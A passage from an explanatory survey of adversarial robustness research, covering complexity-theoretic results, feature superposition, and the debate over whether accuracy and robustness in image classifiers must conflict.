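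Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", because it shows only that the error is below one half, not how far below. They also describe a learner that does well on every structured problem, but the learner needs well-chosen training data, and a real computer could only approximate it. They doubt that even the best algorithm would perform well without good data.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for the same bias toward simplicity in real networks. They showed that network designs intended for images could also compress datasets from seemingly unrelated fields. Language models tended to generate sequences of low complexity, even untrained models with random parameters, so the bias must come partly from the design of the networks. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems also tend to produce simple data,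 which would explain why a few kinds of network now work on so many tasks. This evidence is about typical data and doesn't bear on inputs that someone has selected because the network gets them wrong.

### How small the advantage is in optimisation

Optimisation is the task of finding the input with the highest score by testing one input at a time. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) proved that some search methods beat others when simple targets have more weight, provided there are enough possible inputs. But the advantage is at most a constant factor, because every method's expected number of tests grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs, as it does for random search.

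Everitt and colleagues trace this to targets that are both simple and hard to search. A needle-in-a-haystack function is 0 for every input except one, where it is 1. A test that returns 0 rules out only the input tested, so if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere among N inputs, every method needs (N + 1)/2 tests on average. Yet the function has a short description. With a million inputs, stating the needle's position takes about 20 bits, whereas describing a random function with values 0 and 1 takes about a million. The universal distribution therefore gives these functions enough weight that the average number of tests grows with N.

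Everitt and colleagues warn against overinterpreting their result. As in Li and Vitányi's theorem, the constant may be tiny, so methods could still differ greatly in practice. The result does show that a simple target can be hard.

### Simple targets and chosen inputs

Everitt and colleagues also prove a result more relevant to opponents. For any computable search method, Li and Vitányi's construction for finding an algorithm's slowest input can also find the target on which the method does worst. A method with a short description therefore always has a worst target with a fairly short description.

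A comment under Byrnes's post gives a similar construction for predictors, in which each digit of a sequence is whichever of 0 and 1 the predictor considers less likely. The predictor therefore never assigns the actual next digit a probability above one half. If the predictor is computable, a slightly longer program can print the whole sequence, so the sequence is orderly, but its order depends on the predictor's mistakes.

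In both constructions the opponent decides the answers, or equivalently the target. If the system has learned the target imperfectly, an opponent who chooses only the input can also make it fail. For example, a system might add 20-digit numbers correctly unless a carry has to pass through ten or more columns after the one where it starts. A carry passes through a column only when the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten for random digits. The chance that a random pair of numbers needs such a long carry is less than one in two billion, so ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the fault. An opponent who knows about the fault can trigger it by adding 1 to a number made of twenty 9s.

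Addition, the target in this example, is highly structured. The system's typical-case performance is nearly perfect, yet it fails on a simple input. Yudkowsky's argument that the universe is ordered explains why a system can learn to add from examples, but a low average error does not show that the system makes no errors. The no-free-lunch theorem does not make errors inevitable, since the school method of addition has none.

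Another commenter suggests that the theorem implies one should plan for the worst case against an equal or stronger opponent. A reply correctly points out that every plan does equally well under the uniform average, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one. A better reason to plan for the worst case is that the opponent moves second.

### Average-case and worst-case hardness

For one large class of problems, compression has a proven connection to the difference between typical and worst cases. The results come from complexity theory, which studies how much computing time problems require. In this field, an algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

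The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems for which a fast program can check a proposed proof of "yes". In one example, the Hamiltonian path problem, the task is to decide whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once. Nobody has found a fast algorithm that works on every network, and most researchers believe there is none. But Hirahara (2021), in *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions*, notes that known algorithms solve the problem on randomly generated networks in average time proportional to the size of the input.

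Every problem in NP might be easy on average, even though some are hard in the worst case. Bogdanov and Trevisan call it a major open question whether worst-case hardness in NP implies average-case hardness.

The polynomial hierarchy is a class of problems that contains NP and also includes questions such as "is there a move that leaves me a winning answer to every reply?", with any fixed number of turns. Suppose every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average for every distribution that a fast program can sample from. Hirahara proved that every problem in it then has an algorithm that takes at most 2^(O(n/log n)) steps on every input of length n. Ignoring constants, this is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for n = 1,000, which is still far too slow to use, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for trying every string of that length. Good average performance over enough distributions therefore implies a better worst-case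 guarantee, whereas under a conservation law it would mean worse performance somewhere else.

The proof uses time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string within a given number of steps. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, explain how this complexity determines which inputs are hard. If the hierarchy is easy on average, there is an algorithm whose running time on an input x is roughly

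$$2^{K_{\text{fast}}(x)-K(x)},$$

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x and K_fast(x) is the length of the shortest one that also runs fast. (The fast programs have some technical help, including random choices and answers to certain hard problems.) Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, whether fast or slow, so the two lengths are nearly equal and the algorithm finishes quickly. The slow inputs are those with a short description that takes a long time to unpack. If the shortest program for x has 100 bits and the shortest fast one has 160, the algorithm needs about 2⁶⁰ steps. Hard inputs, on this account, have hidden structure.

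Researchers don't yet know whether average-case ease implies fast algorithms for every input or only Hirahara's slower ones. Goldberg and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to a question about estimating time-bounded complexity. The estimator must distinguish strings that a short program can print in t steps from strings that no comparably short program can print even with more time. It may give either answer for strings in between.

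The problem's difficulty depends on how much extra time the second group gets. The standard version raises the limit from t to a power of t, while the mild version adds only an amount that depends on the string's length. For a 100-character string and a limit of one million steps, the standard version might raise the limit to a trillion and the mild version to 1,010,000. The mild version is harder because fewer strings fall between the two groups. Goldberg and colleagues showed that the standard version has a fast algorithm exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and the mild version has one exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. Proving that average-case ease implies worst-case ease would therefore require showing that a fast algorithm for the standard version leads to one for the mild version.

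The equivalence helps explain why every known proof of Hirahara's theorem relies on Kolmogorov complexity. *A Simpler Proof of the Worst-Case to Average-Case Reduction for Polynomial Hierarchy* (Goldberg and Kabanets, 2022), for example, uses the idea that describing two strings together takes about as many bits as describing the first and then the second given the first. Goldberg and colleagues also found that if all programs could consult a certain hypothetical oracle, the standard version would be easy and the mild version hard. Many arguments in complexity theory remain valid in the presence of any oracle, but a proof that the mild version is easy whenever the standard version is must use at least one step that would fail in the presence of some oracle.

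The theorems concern how long the best possible algorithms take, whereas an adversarial example makes a fast classifier give a wrong answer. They also assume good average performance on every problem in the hierarchy and on every distribution a fast program can sample from. A trained system does well on one task and roughly one distribution, so Hirahara's theorem gives no guarantee about its worst case.

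### Superposition as compression inside a network

Neural networks may also compress information internally, in a way that opponents can use. Each layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property that the network represents, such as "mentions a dog" or "is in French", and they usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more features if their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as an arrangement of overlapping directions from which a decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

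The smallest case stores two features, a and b, in a single number h = a − b. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise positive. The next layer reads a as h when h is positive, and b as −h when h is negative. If only one feature is present, the reading is exact. If both are present with a strength of 1, h is zero and the next layer reads both as zero. When the features are rare, this hardly affects the average error, but an adversary can hide a by adding b.

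With many features, the interference adds up. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, reading feature j gives

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i),$$

where vⱼ · vᵢ measures how much the two directions overlap. Suppose feature j overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. An ordinary input on which three of them have strength 1 disturbs the reading by 0.3, and the next layer can learn to ignore disturbances of that size. An opponent who gives all 100 a strength of only 0.1 disturbs it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if feature j were fully present.

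Features compete for space, unlike correct answers. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) describes superposition as compression beyond the point where a layer can keep its features from interfering with each other. The evidence that superposition causes adversarial examples is strongest in small artificial networks, where experimenters know what the features are.

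Gorton and Lewis trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The networks used more superposition when features were rarer, and their vulnerability to small adversarial changes generally rose with it. Vulnerability fell temporarily when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, as in h = a − b, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the average interference in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one.

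*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the right answer can be recalculated after every attack. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. The network had to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes, so the directions representing the classes overlapped. These overlaps predicted which changes to the input an automated attack would find. The similarity between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded.

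The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks with different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that made one of these networks mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", in a pattern that the overlaps between classes predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and observed patterns averaged 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions, but only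 0.16 when they had ten. Most CIFAR-10 classifiers have at least ten dimensions just before the output, and attacks on them still succeed, so overlap between classes is unlikely to be the whole cause.

However, a wide layer may use few of its dimensions. When Stevinson and colleagues removed the narrow layer and strengthened weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

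The narrowest layer also hurt typical-case performance. Standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.7% with two dimensions and 89.3% with ten. In this experiment, adding dimensions both reduced interference and improved standard accuracy.

No one has a way to change superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ResNet18, a widely used image classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained classifiers, which suggests that those classifiers had less superposition. Attacks also activated more features than ordinary images did. A strong attack raised the average number in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis say that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off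 is unavoidable, because removing superposition also removes the extra capacity it provides.

Bereska and colleagues found evidence against the simple version of this hypothesis. They also used sparse autoencoders, and estimated how many separate features a layer effectively represents from how evenly its activity is spread across them. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower that number. It fell for difficult tasks and small networks, but rose for easier tasks and networks with spare capacity, even as those networks became more robust. The pattern held across several types of network, including ResNet-18, and on datasets from handwritten digits to CIFAR-10. This suggests that a network must give up features to become robust mainly when its capacity is limited. If so, the loss that Gorton and Lewis describe depends on the size of the network and the difficulty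 of the task.

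## The view that accuracy and robustness conflict on real tasks

Another view is that the conflict comes from the data, so a larger network would not remove it, even though its features would have more room. If some of the most predictive patterns in photographs are ones that an opponent can easily change, a classifier that uses them will be fragile and one that ignores them will be less accurate.

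Early comparisons suggested that accuracy and robustness conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports that, among 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the more accurate ones could be fooled by smaller changes to an image. By one of the paper's fitted formulas, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts the size of the change needed by about two-thirds. The formula describes those 18 models and is not a general law, because it gives a size of zero at 86% accuracy, which cannot be right for a classifier that labels most images correctly. The correlation also does not explain why the more accurate classifiers were easier to fool.

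### One strong feature and many weak ones

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, with its one robust feature and many weak ones, shows how data alone can force a conflict. In symbols, the correct answer y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, x₁ is the robust feature and the d others are weak:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

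The notation on the right means that each weak feature follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the answer only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean, 0.03y, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

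An opponent who can move every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. The average then has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign is right only about 0.1% of the time, even though each change is tiny compared with the feature's spread of 1. The opponent gains nothing by changing x₁, because moving it from 1 to 0.94 doesn't change its sign. If the limit were 0.01 instead, averaging would still be right 97.7% of the time, and at 0.03 it would do no better than chance.

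The proof of their limit on robust accuracy shows why no other way of combining the features avoids the problem. After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution they have in ordinary examples of the opposite class, so the attack cannot be detected from them alone. x₁ and the weak features point to the same class with probability p on ordinary examples, and to different classes with probability p on attacked ones.

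Let b be how often a classifier gives the answer x₁ points to when the two kinds of evidence disagree, and let a be how often it contradicts both when they agree, averaged over the two classes. Its error rate on ordinary examples is δ = pa + (1 − p)b. Against this opponent, it is right when it follows x₁ in a disagreement and x₁ is correct, or when it contradicts both and both are wrong. Since p is at least one half,

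$$\text{robust accuracy}\le pb+(1-p)a\le\frac{p}{1-p}\big(pa+(1-p)b\big)=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

When p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, because disagreements make up 5% of ordinary examples and 95% of attacked ones. A classifier that follows x₁ in every disagreement loses 5 points of standard accuracy and gains 95 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with at least 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy.

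The bound holds for a model of any size, even if its designer knows the distribution exactly, so the conflict on this task is statistical. The bound assumes that the opponent can move each weak feature by at least 2η and that x₁ is sometimes wrong. The conflict also depends on the scarcity of strong features. If the task had five independent features like x₁, a majority vote among them would be right 99.9% of the time, as often as the average of the weak features, and the opponent could not change any of the votes.

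Tsipras and colleagues proved that, when the weak features are slightly stronger, ordinary training of a standard linear method finds the fragile solution, with over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training of the same method produces a classifier that uses only x₁.

Their experiments on real images fit this account. When the training set was small, adversarial training could improve standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced standard accuracy. If a shortage of data had caused this loss, more data should have reduced it. However, these experiments did not go beyond the standard datasets.

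People seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly, which suggests that photographs contain more reliable evidence than this task does. Tsipras and colleagues reply that classifiers are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, perhaps because they use brittle patterns that people ignore.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such patterns in real photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, a useful but non-robust feature is one for which

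$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0.$$

A weak feature tends to agree with the answer on ordinary inputs, but an opponent can make it disagree. In the worked example, each weak feature scores 0.03 on ordinary inputs and −0.03 when an opponent changes them, while x₁ scores 0.9 and 0.84.

To test whether such features exist in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier. For each training image, they chose a different label and altered the image slightly until the classifier gave that label. On CIFAR-10, the total change was at most 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squares. If the change is spread evenly over the image, each colour value moves by less than 1% of its range. They stored each altered image with its new label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained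 a new classifier from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

They did this in two ways. In one version, they chose the new labels at random, so what a person sees in an image is almost unrelated to its label. In the other, they gave each image the label of the next class on the list, so the visible content consistently indicates the wrong answer. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images, including images from Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

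| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images with the next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The last row is more striking because a classifier that had learned from the visible content would have labelled every test dog as the class after "dog". The small alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the new class. When the team made the alterations with an adversarially trained classifier instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with next-class labels.

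A companion experiment removed non-robust features from the training data. For each image, Ilyas and colleagues altered an unrelated photograph until an adversarially trained network responded to both images in the same way. Features that the network did not respond to still came from the unrelated photograph, so they had no connection with the original image's label. Ordinary training on the altered images gave 85.4% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% robust accuracy against changes with a total size of up to 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. Since the training method was the same, the difference in vulnerability came from the data.

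The same idea could explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, if both networks have learned the same brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images labeled as the next class. Designs that learned more from those images were easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original classifier. This result is compatible with the superposition explanation of transfer.

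### What critics disputed

Published replies to the paper questioned how much its experiments prove. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a small alteration might also shift robust features slightly towards the new label. Ilyas and colleagues report his estimate that this effect could account for a little of the accuracy in the version with random labels. It cannot easily explain the accuracy in the version with the next class's label, because robust features there point to the wrong answer.

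Another reply, by Preetum Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier could learn nothing that carried over to ordinary images. Some adversarial examples are therefore errors that reflect no useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and disputes that the non-robust features are real features.

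A classifier may not need non-robust features even if they are useful. Suppose every photograph of an animal had a faint mark in one corner that identified the species. The mark would be useful and easy to alter, but if the animal itself were always recognisable, a classifier could ignore the mark without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial dataset of this type, in which ordinary training finds a non-robust classifier although a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists. Their experiments make a statistical conflict between accuracy and robustness on photographs plausible, because they establish that non-robust features carry real information. Proving that the conflict exists would also require showing that robust features cannot supply the same information.

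### The opponent's measure of distance

Whether a feature is robust depends on the threat model as well as the data. Ilyas and colleagues analysed this for two normally distributed classes. In a simple example, feature A has a mean of ±1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 0.5, while feature B has a mean of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The class means are two standard deviations from zero for A and five for B, so B is the better evidence.

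The most accurate linear rule weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which is 4 for A and 500 for B. An average positive example scores 4 × 1 + 500 × 0.05 = 29. An opponent who can move an example by a distance of 0.1 moves it almost entirely along B, which lowers the score by about 50 and reverses nearly every answer. A classifier that uses only A is right 97.7% of the time on ordinary examples and 96.4% under the same attack.

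A distance of 0.1 is small on the opponent's scale but amounts to ten standard deviations of feature B. Ilyas and colleagues proved that vulnerability in this setting comes from this mismatch, and that, for a given total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction. Adversarial training compensates by treating the data as noisier than they are, which lowers the weight on features like B. The conflict is statistical, as in Tsipras and colleagues' task, but it applies to one pairing of data and threat model. If the threat model measured changes on the data's own scale, B would not be especially vulnerable.

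### Brittle features that also cause mistakes

*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same networks on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, both versions were right on 66.1% of the images, only the ordinary version on 10.0%, and only the robust version on 4.3%. The robust version therefore lost 10.0 points and gained 4.3, which left it 5.7 points less accurate. Other networks gave similar figures at comparable limits on the opponent. The gain suggests that brittle features sometimes hurt on ordinary images, because if they only ever helped, the ordinary version would be right wherever the robust one was.

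Training against larger adversarial changes made the tradeoff worse. When Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained against changes up to six times as large as the weakest setting allowed, the share of images that only the ordinary model classified correctly rose from 7.6% to 16.9%. The share that only the robust model classified correctly fell from 4.6% to 3.6%. These are observed gaps, but a statistical conflict between accuracy and robustness would produce the same pattern.

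Zhang and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's extra mistakes to misleading fine detail, which they call natural jammers. When they blurred away fine detail, the ordinary network correctly labelled 31.8% of the images that only the robust network had labelled correctly before. Part of this improvement may have come from small changes tipping borderline answers. They had selected only images that the ordinary network got wrong, so any change in its answers could only improve its score. Cropping 2% from the edges moved about a third of the images out of this group and a similar number of others into it, as one might also expect of borderline cases.

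They also transferred the fine detail from misleading images to images that both networks had labelled correctly. The ordinary network then gave the misleading image's wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. The detail apparently causes errors only in combination with the rest of its original image, so a designer could not fix the problem by deleting a short list of bad patterns.

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to raise accuracy and observe a fall in robustness, but their evidence is weaker. Inserting rows and columns of constant-valued pixels into CIFAR-10 images raised a network's standard accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63%, while its average robust accuracy fell from 0.06% to 0.00%. The original network had almost no robustness to lose, so the result hardly tests for a trade-off.

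When Bai and colleagues reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after each attack, average accuracy under attack rose to 81.87%. This indicates that the attacks had relied mainly on the inserted pixels. It does not measure robustness, because the attacks did not account for the reset, and an attacker who knew about it would alter only the original pixels. The inserted pixels are the same in every image and carry no information about the answer, so they are not useful features. Because they never change during training, ordinary training never penalises a strong reaction to changes in them. As in Nakkiran's examples, a network could lose this weakness without giving up any evidence about the answer.

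### Rare errors on high-dimensional spheres

A different argument is that vulnerability results from ordinary error. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A two-layer network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

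The experimenters then searched for mistakes by moving points along their own sphere, which cannot change the correct answer. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to a mistake was 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

The reason is concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional space. On a globe, a cap around the north pole with 1% of the surface extends only 11.5 degrees from the pole, so most points are far from it. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. For n = 500 that is about 0.045, so nearly all the surface lies close to the equator, whichever direction counts as north. A cap with 1% of the surface then begins at a height of 2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.10, only 6 degrees from the equator, and a typical point is about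 0.10 from the cap.

A known theorem states that a cap is the arrangement of a given area that keeps the rest of the sphere furthest from it on average. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, 0.21 for one in a million and 0.27 for one in a billion. Reducing errors ten-million-fold makes the nearest one only about 2.6 times as far away.

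On this dataset, any classifier with an appreciable error rate must have errors close to most points. But the theorem does not require sacrificing accuracy for robustness, because a lower error rate allows the errors to be farther away, and the bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues obtained such a classifier by training a simpler network, designed to suit the task, on the same 50 million points. When trained on one million points, the same network made no mistakes on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples, so robustness here required more data.

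They also started that simpler network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. The average loss fell, but the worst loss rose, and the search found adversarial examples again after 1,000 steps. The network multiplies each squared coordinate by a learned factor and adds the results. For a typical point, factors that are too high and too low largely cancel out, so training on average loss did not keep every factor right. An opponent can then choose a point that lies mostly along the coordinates with wrong factors.

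Photographs do not have the geometry of a sphere. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and lay at an average distance of about 6.5 from the digits. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so it was far more vulnerable than its error rate required. The digits vary mostly along a few directions, and errors could in principle lie far out along one of them. Adversarial training can therefore improve robustness on such data without first reducing ordinary error.

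### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

A task may have a robust classifier that no practical method can find. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) gave four possible reasons why known methods fail to produce robust classifiers. A robust classifier might not exist, finding one might take too much data or too much computation, or researchers might not yet have discovered the right algorithm. They doubted the first reason, since people appear to be fairly robust.

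They also proved that data need not be the main obstacle. If a list of candidate classifiers contains a robust one, a learner can test every candidate against every allowed change to a sample of examples and keep the best. The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so 2ᵈ candidates need on the order of d examples. The computation, however, grows with the number of candidates itself. If d is 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the sample might contain some thousands of examples, but the learner would have to test 2³⁰⁷² candidates.

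Bubeck and colleagues then constructed a task on which a very common type of method cannot avoid such a search. The two classes differ clearly, but only within a few hidden directions, where their averages, spreads and many finer statistics still match those of random noise. A faint additional signal reveals the class on ordinary inputs, but an opponent can erase it. They proved that a method that learns only from averages over the data needs a number of measurements that grows exponentially with the dimension to learn a robust classifier. Most training methods, including the one behind neural networks, learn in this way. The proof covers only the difficulty of learning the robust classifier, which might be easy to run once learned.

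A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), extended the result to all fast learning methods by relying on a standard assumption in cryptography. A pseudorandom generator expands a short random string into a long one that no fast program can distinguish from truly random bits. In the new task, class 0 inputs are a 0 followed by the generator's output, and class 1 inputs are a 1 followed by random bits. A classifier that reads the first bit is always right. If an opponent sets that bit to 0 on every input, a classifier has to recognise the generator's output, which is practical only with a secret key.

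Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noted that even someone with the key can run this classifier quickly only if the opponent changes very few bits. Their own version uses error-correcting codes, which let a reader recover a message after some of its bits have changed. In this version, there is a fast robust classifier that withstands changes to an eighth of the bits, but no fast method can learn a robust classifier.

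They also constructed tasks for which even running a robust classifier takes too long. For example, an input might contain a very hard question, protected by an error-correcting code, and one extra bit with the answer. An ordinary classifier reads the bit. If an opponent destroys the bit, a classifier can answer only by solving the question, which is possible in principle but would take too long.

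All these results concern how much computation is needed. They differ from Tsipras and colleagues' task in how much a designer can gain by accepting lower standard accuracy. In their task, giving up 5 points of standard accuracy gained 95 points of robust accuracy. In the cryptographic task, giving up standard accuracy gains very little, because a classifier that ignores the revealing bit can do no better than guess.

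Degwekar and colleagues doubt that ordinary tasks have robust classifiers that are hard to learn. They proved that any task with a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn would yield a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse and is the basis of much of cryptography. They write that it would be very surprising if sorting photographs provided one. They suggest that if a robust classifier exists for a natural task, a practical method can probably find it, but researchers have yet to discover that method. The proof applies only to a strict form of hardness, in which one fast opponent defeats every fast learner. A task in which a different opponent defeats each learner could still be hard without yielding a one-way function.

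## The view that the gap reflects too little data and too small models

If Degwekar and colleagues are right that researchers have not yet discovered the right method, robust classifiers may lose accuracy today because of how researchers train them, not because robustness requires it. Several groups have tried to show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on photographs, and to work out how much data and how large a model are needed to find one.

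### How far apart the classes are

If an opponent can turn a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into the same third picture, no classifier can label both correctly after the attack. If the opponent can change each pixel value by at most ε, this is possible only when the two pictures differ by at most 2ε at every pixel. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues looked for such pairs in four standard datasets. For every training and test image, they found the closest training image of a different class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

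| Dataset | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image | Usual cap ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in the last two datasets, even the closest pair is more than 2ε apart.

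Yang and colleagues proved that if this holds for every image that can occur, a perfect classifier exists. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\text{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big),$$

the distance from x to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r. The classifier chooses the class with the lowest value. For an unaltered cat, the value for "cat" is 0 and every other value is at least 2. A change smaller than r moves each value by less than 1, so "cat" stays below 1, the others stay above 1, and the answer remains correct. On CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual cap.

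This classifier requires every possible image of each class, including those nobody has photographed. A learner with only a training set could choose the class of the nearest training image, but a test image may be closer to a training image of the wrong class than to any of the right class. The separation test is also easy to pass. Two images made of 3,072 random pixel values would almost certainly differ by more than 0.2 in at least one value, so a collection of random images with random labels would pass, even though nobody could learn to predict the labels.

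The measurements weaken the explanation that the conflict comes from overlapping classes. The classes overlap in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, but apparently not in the datasets at the usual perturbation caps. The measurements do not establish whether a learner can find the classifier that separates the datasets' classes.

### Networks that are robust only on their training images

On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network in Yang and colleagues' experiments kept about 93% accuracy under attack on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. Without an attack, its accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images, compared with 93.8% on test images for an ordinary network. The network was therefore large enough to be accurate and robust on its training images, but it did not generalise well to new ones. Schmidt and colleagues had found a similar drop of about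 50 percentage points in accuracy under attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

If poor generalisation causes the gap, improving generalisation should raise both standard accuracy and accuracy under attack. Yang and colleagues combined dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in predictions under attack. On SVHN, standard accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, the gains were only about one and two points respectively. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% standard accuracy on SVHN, so some of the gap remained. The attack took only ten steps, and a stronger one might lower the accuracy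 under attack, although a second attack led to similar conclusions.

### How many more examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues use two overlapping clouds of points to show why a learner might need more data to be robust. Suppose each point has 3,072 coordinates, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. The centre of one class is at +1 or −1 in each coordinate, and the centre of the other class has the opposite signs. Each coordinate of an example varies around its class's centre with a standard deviation of 4.5. The learner reverses the signs of examples from the second class, averages all its examples and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

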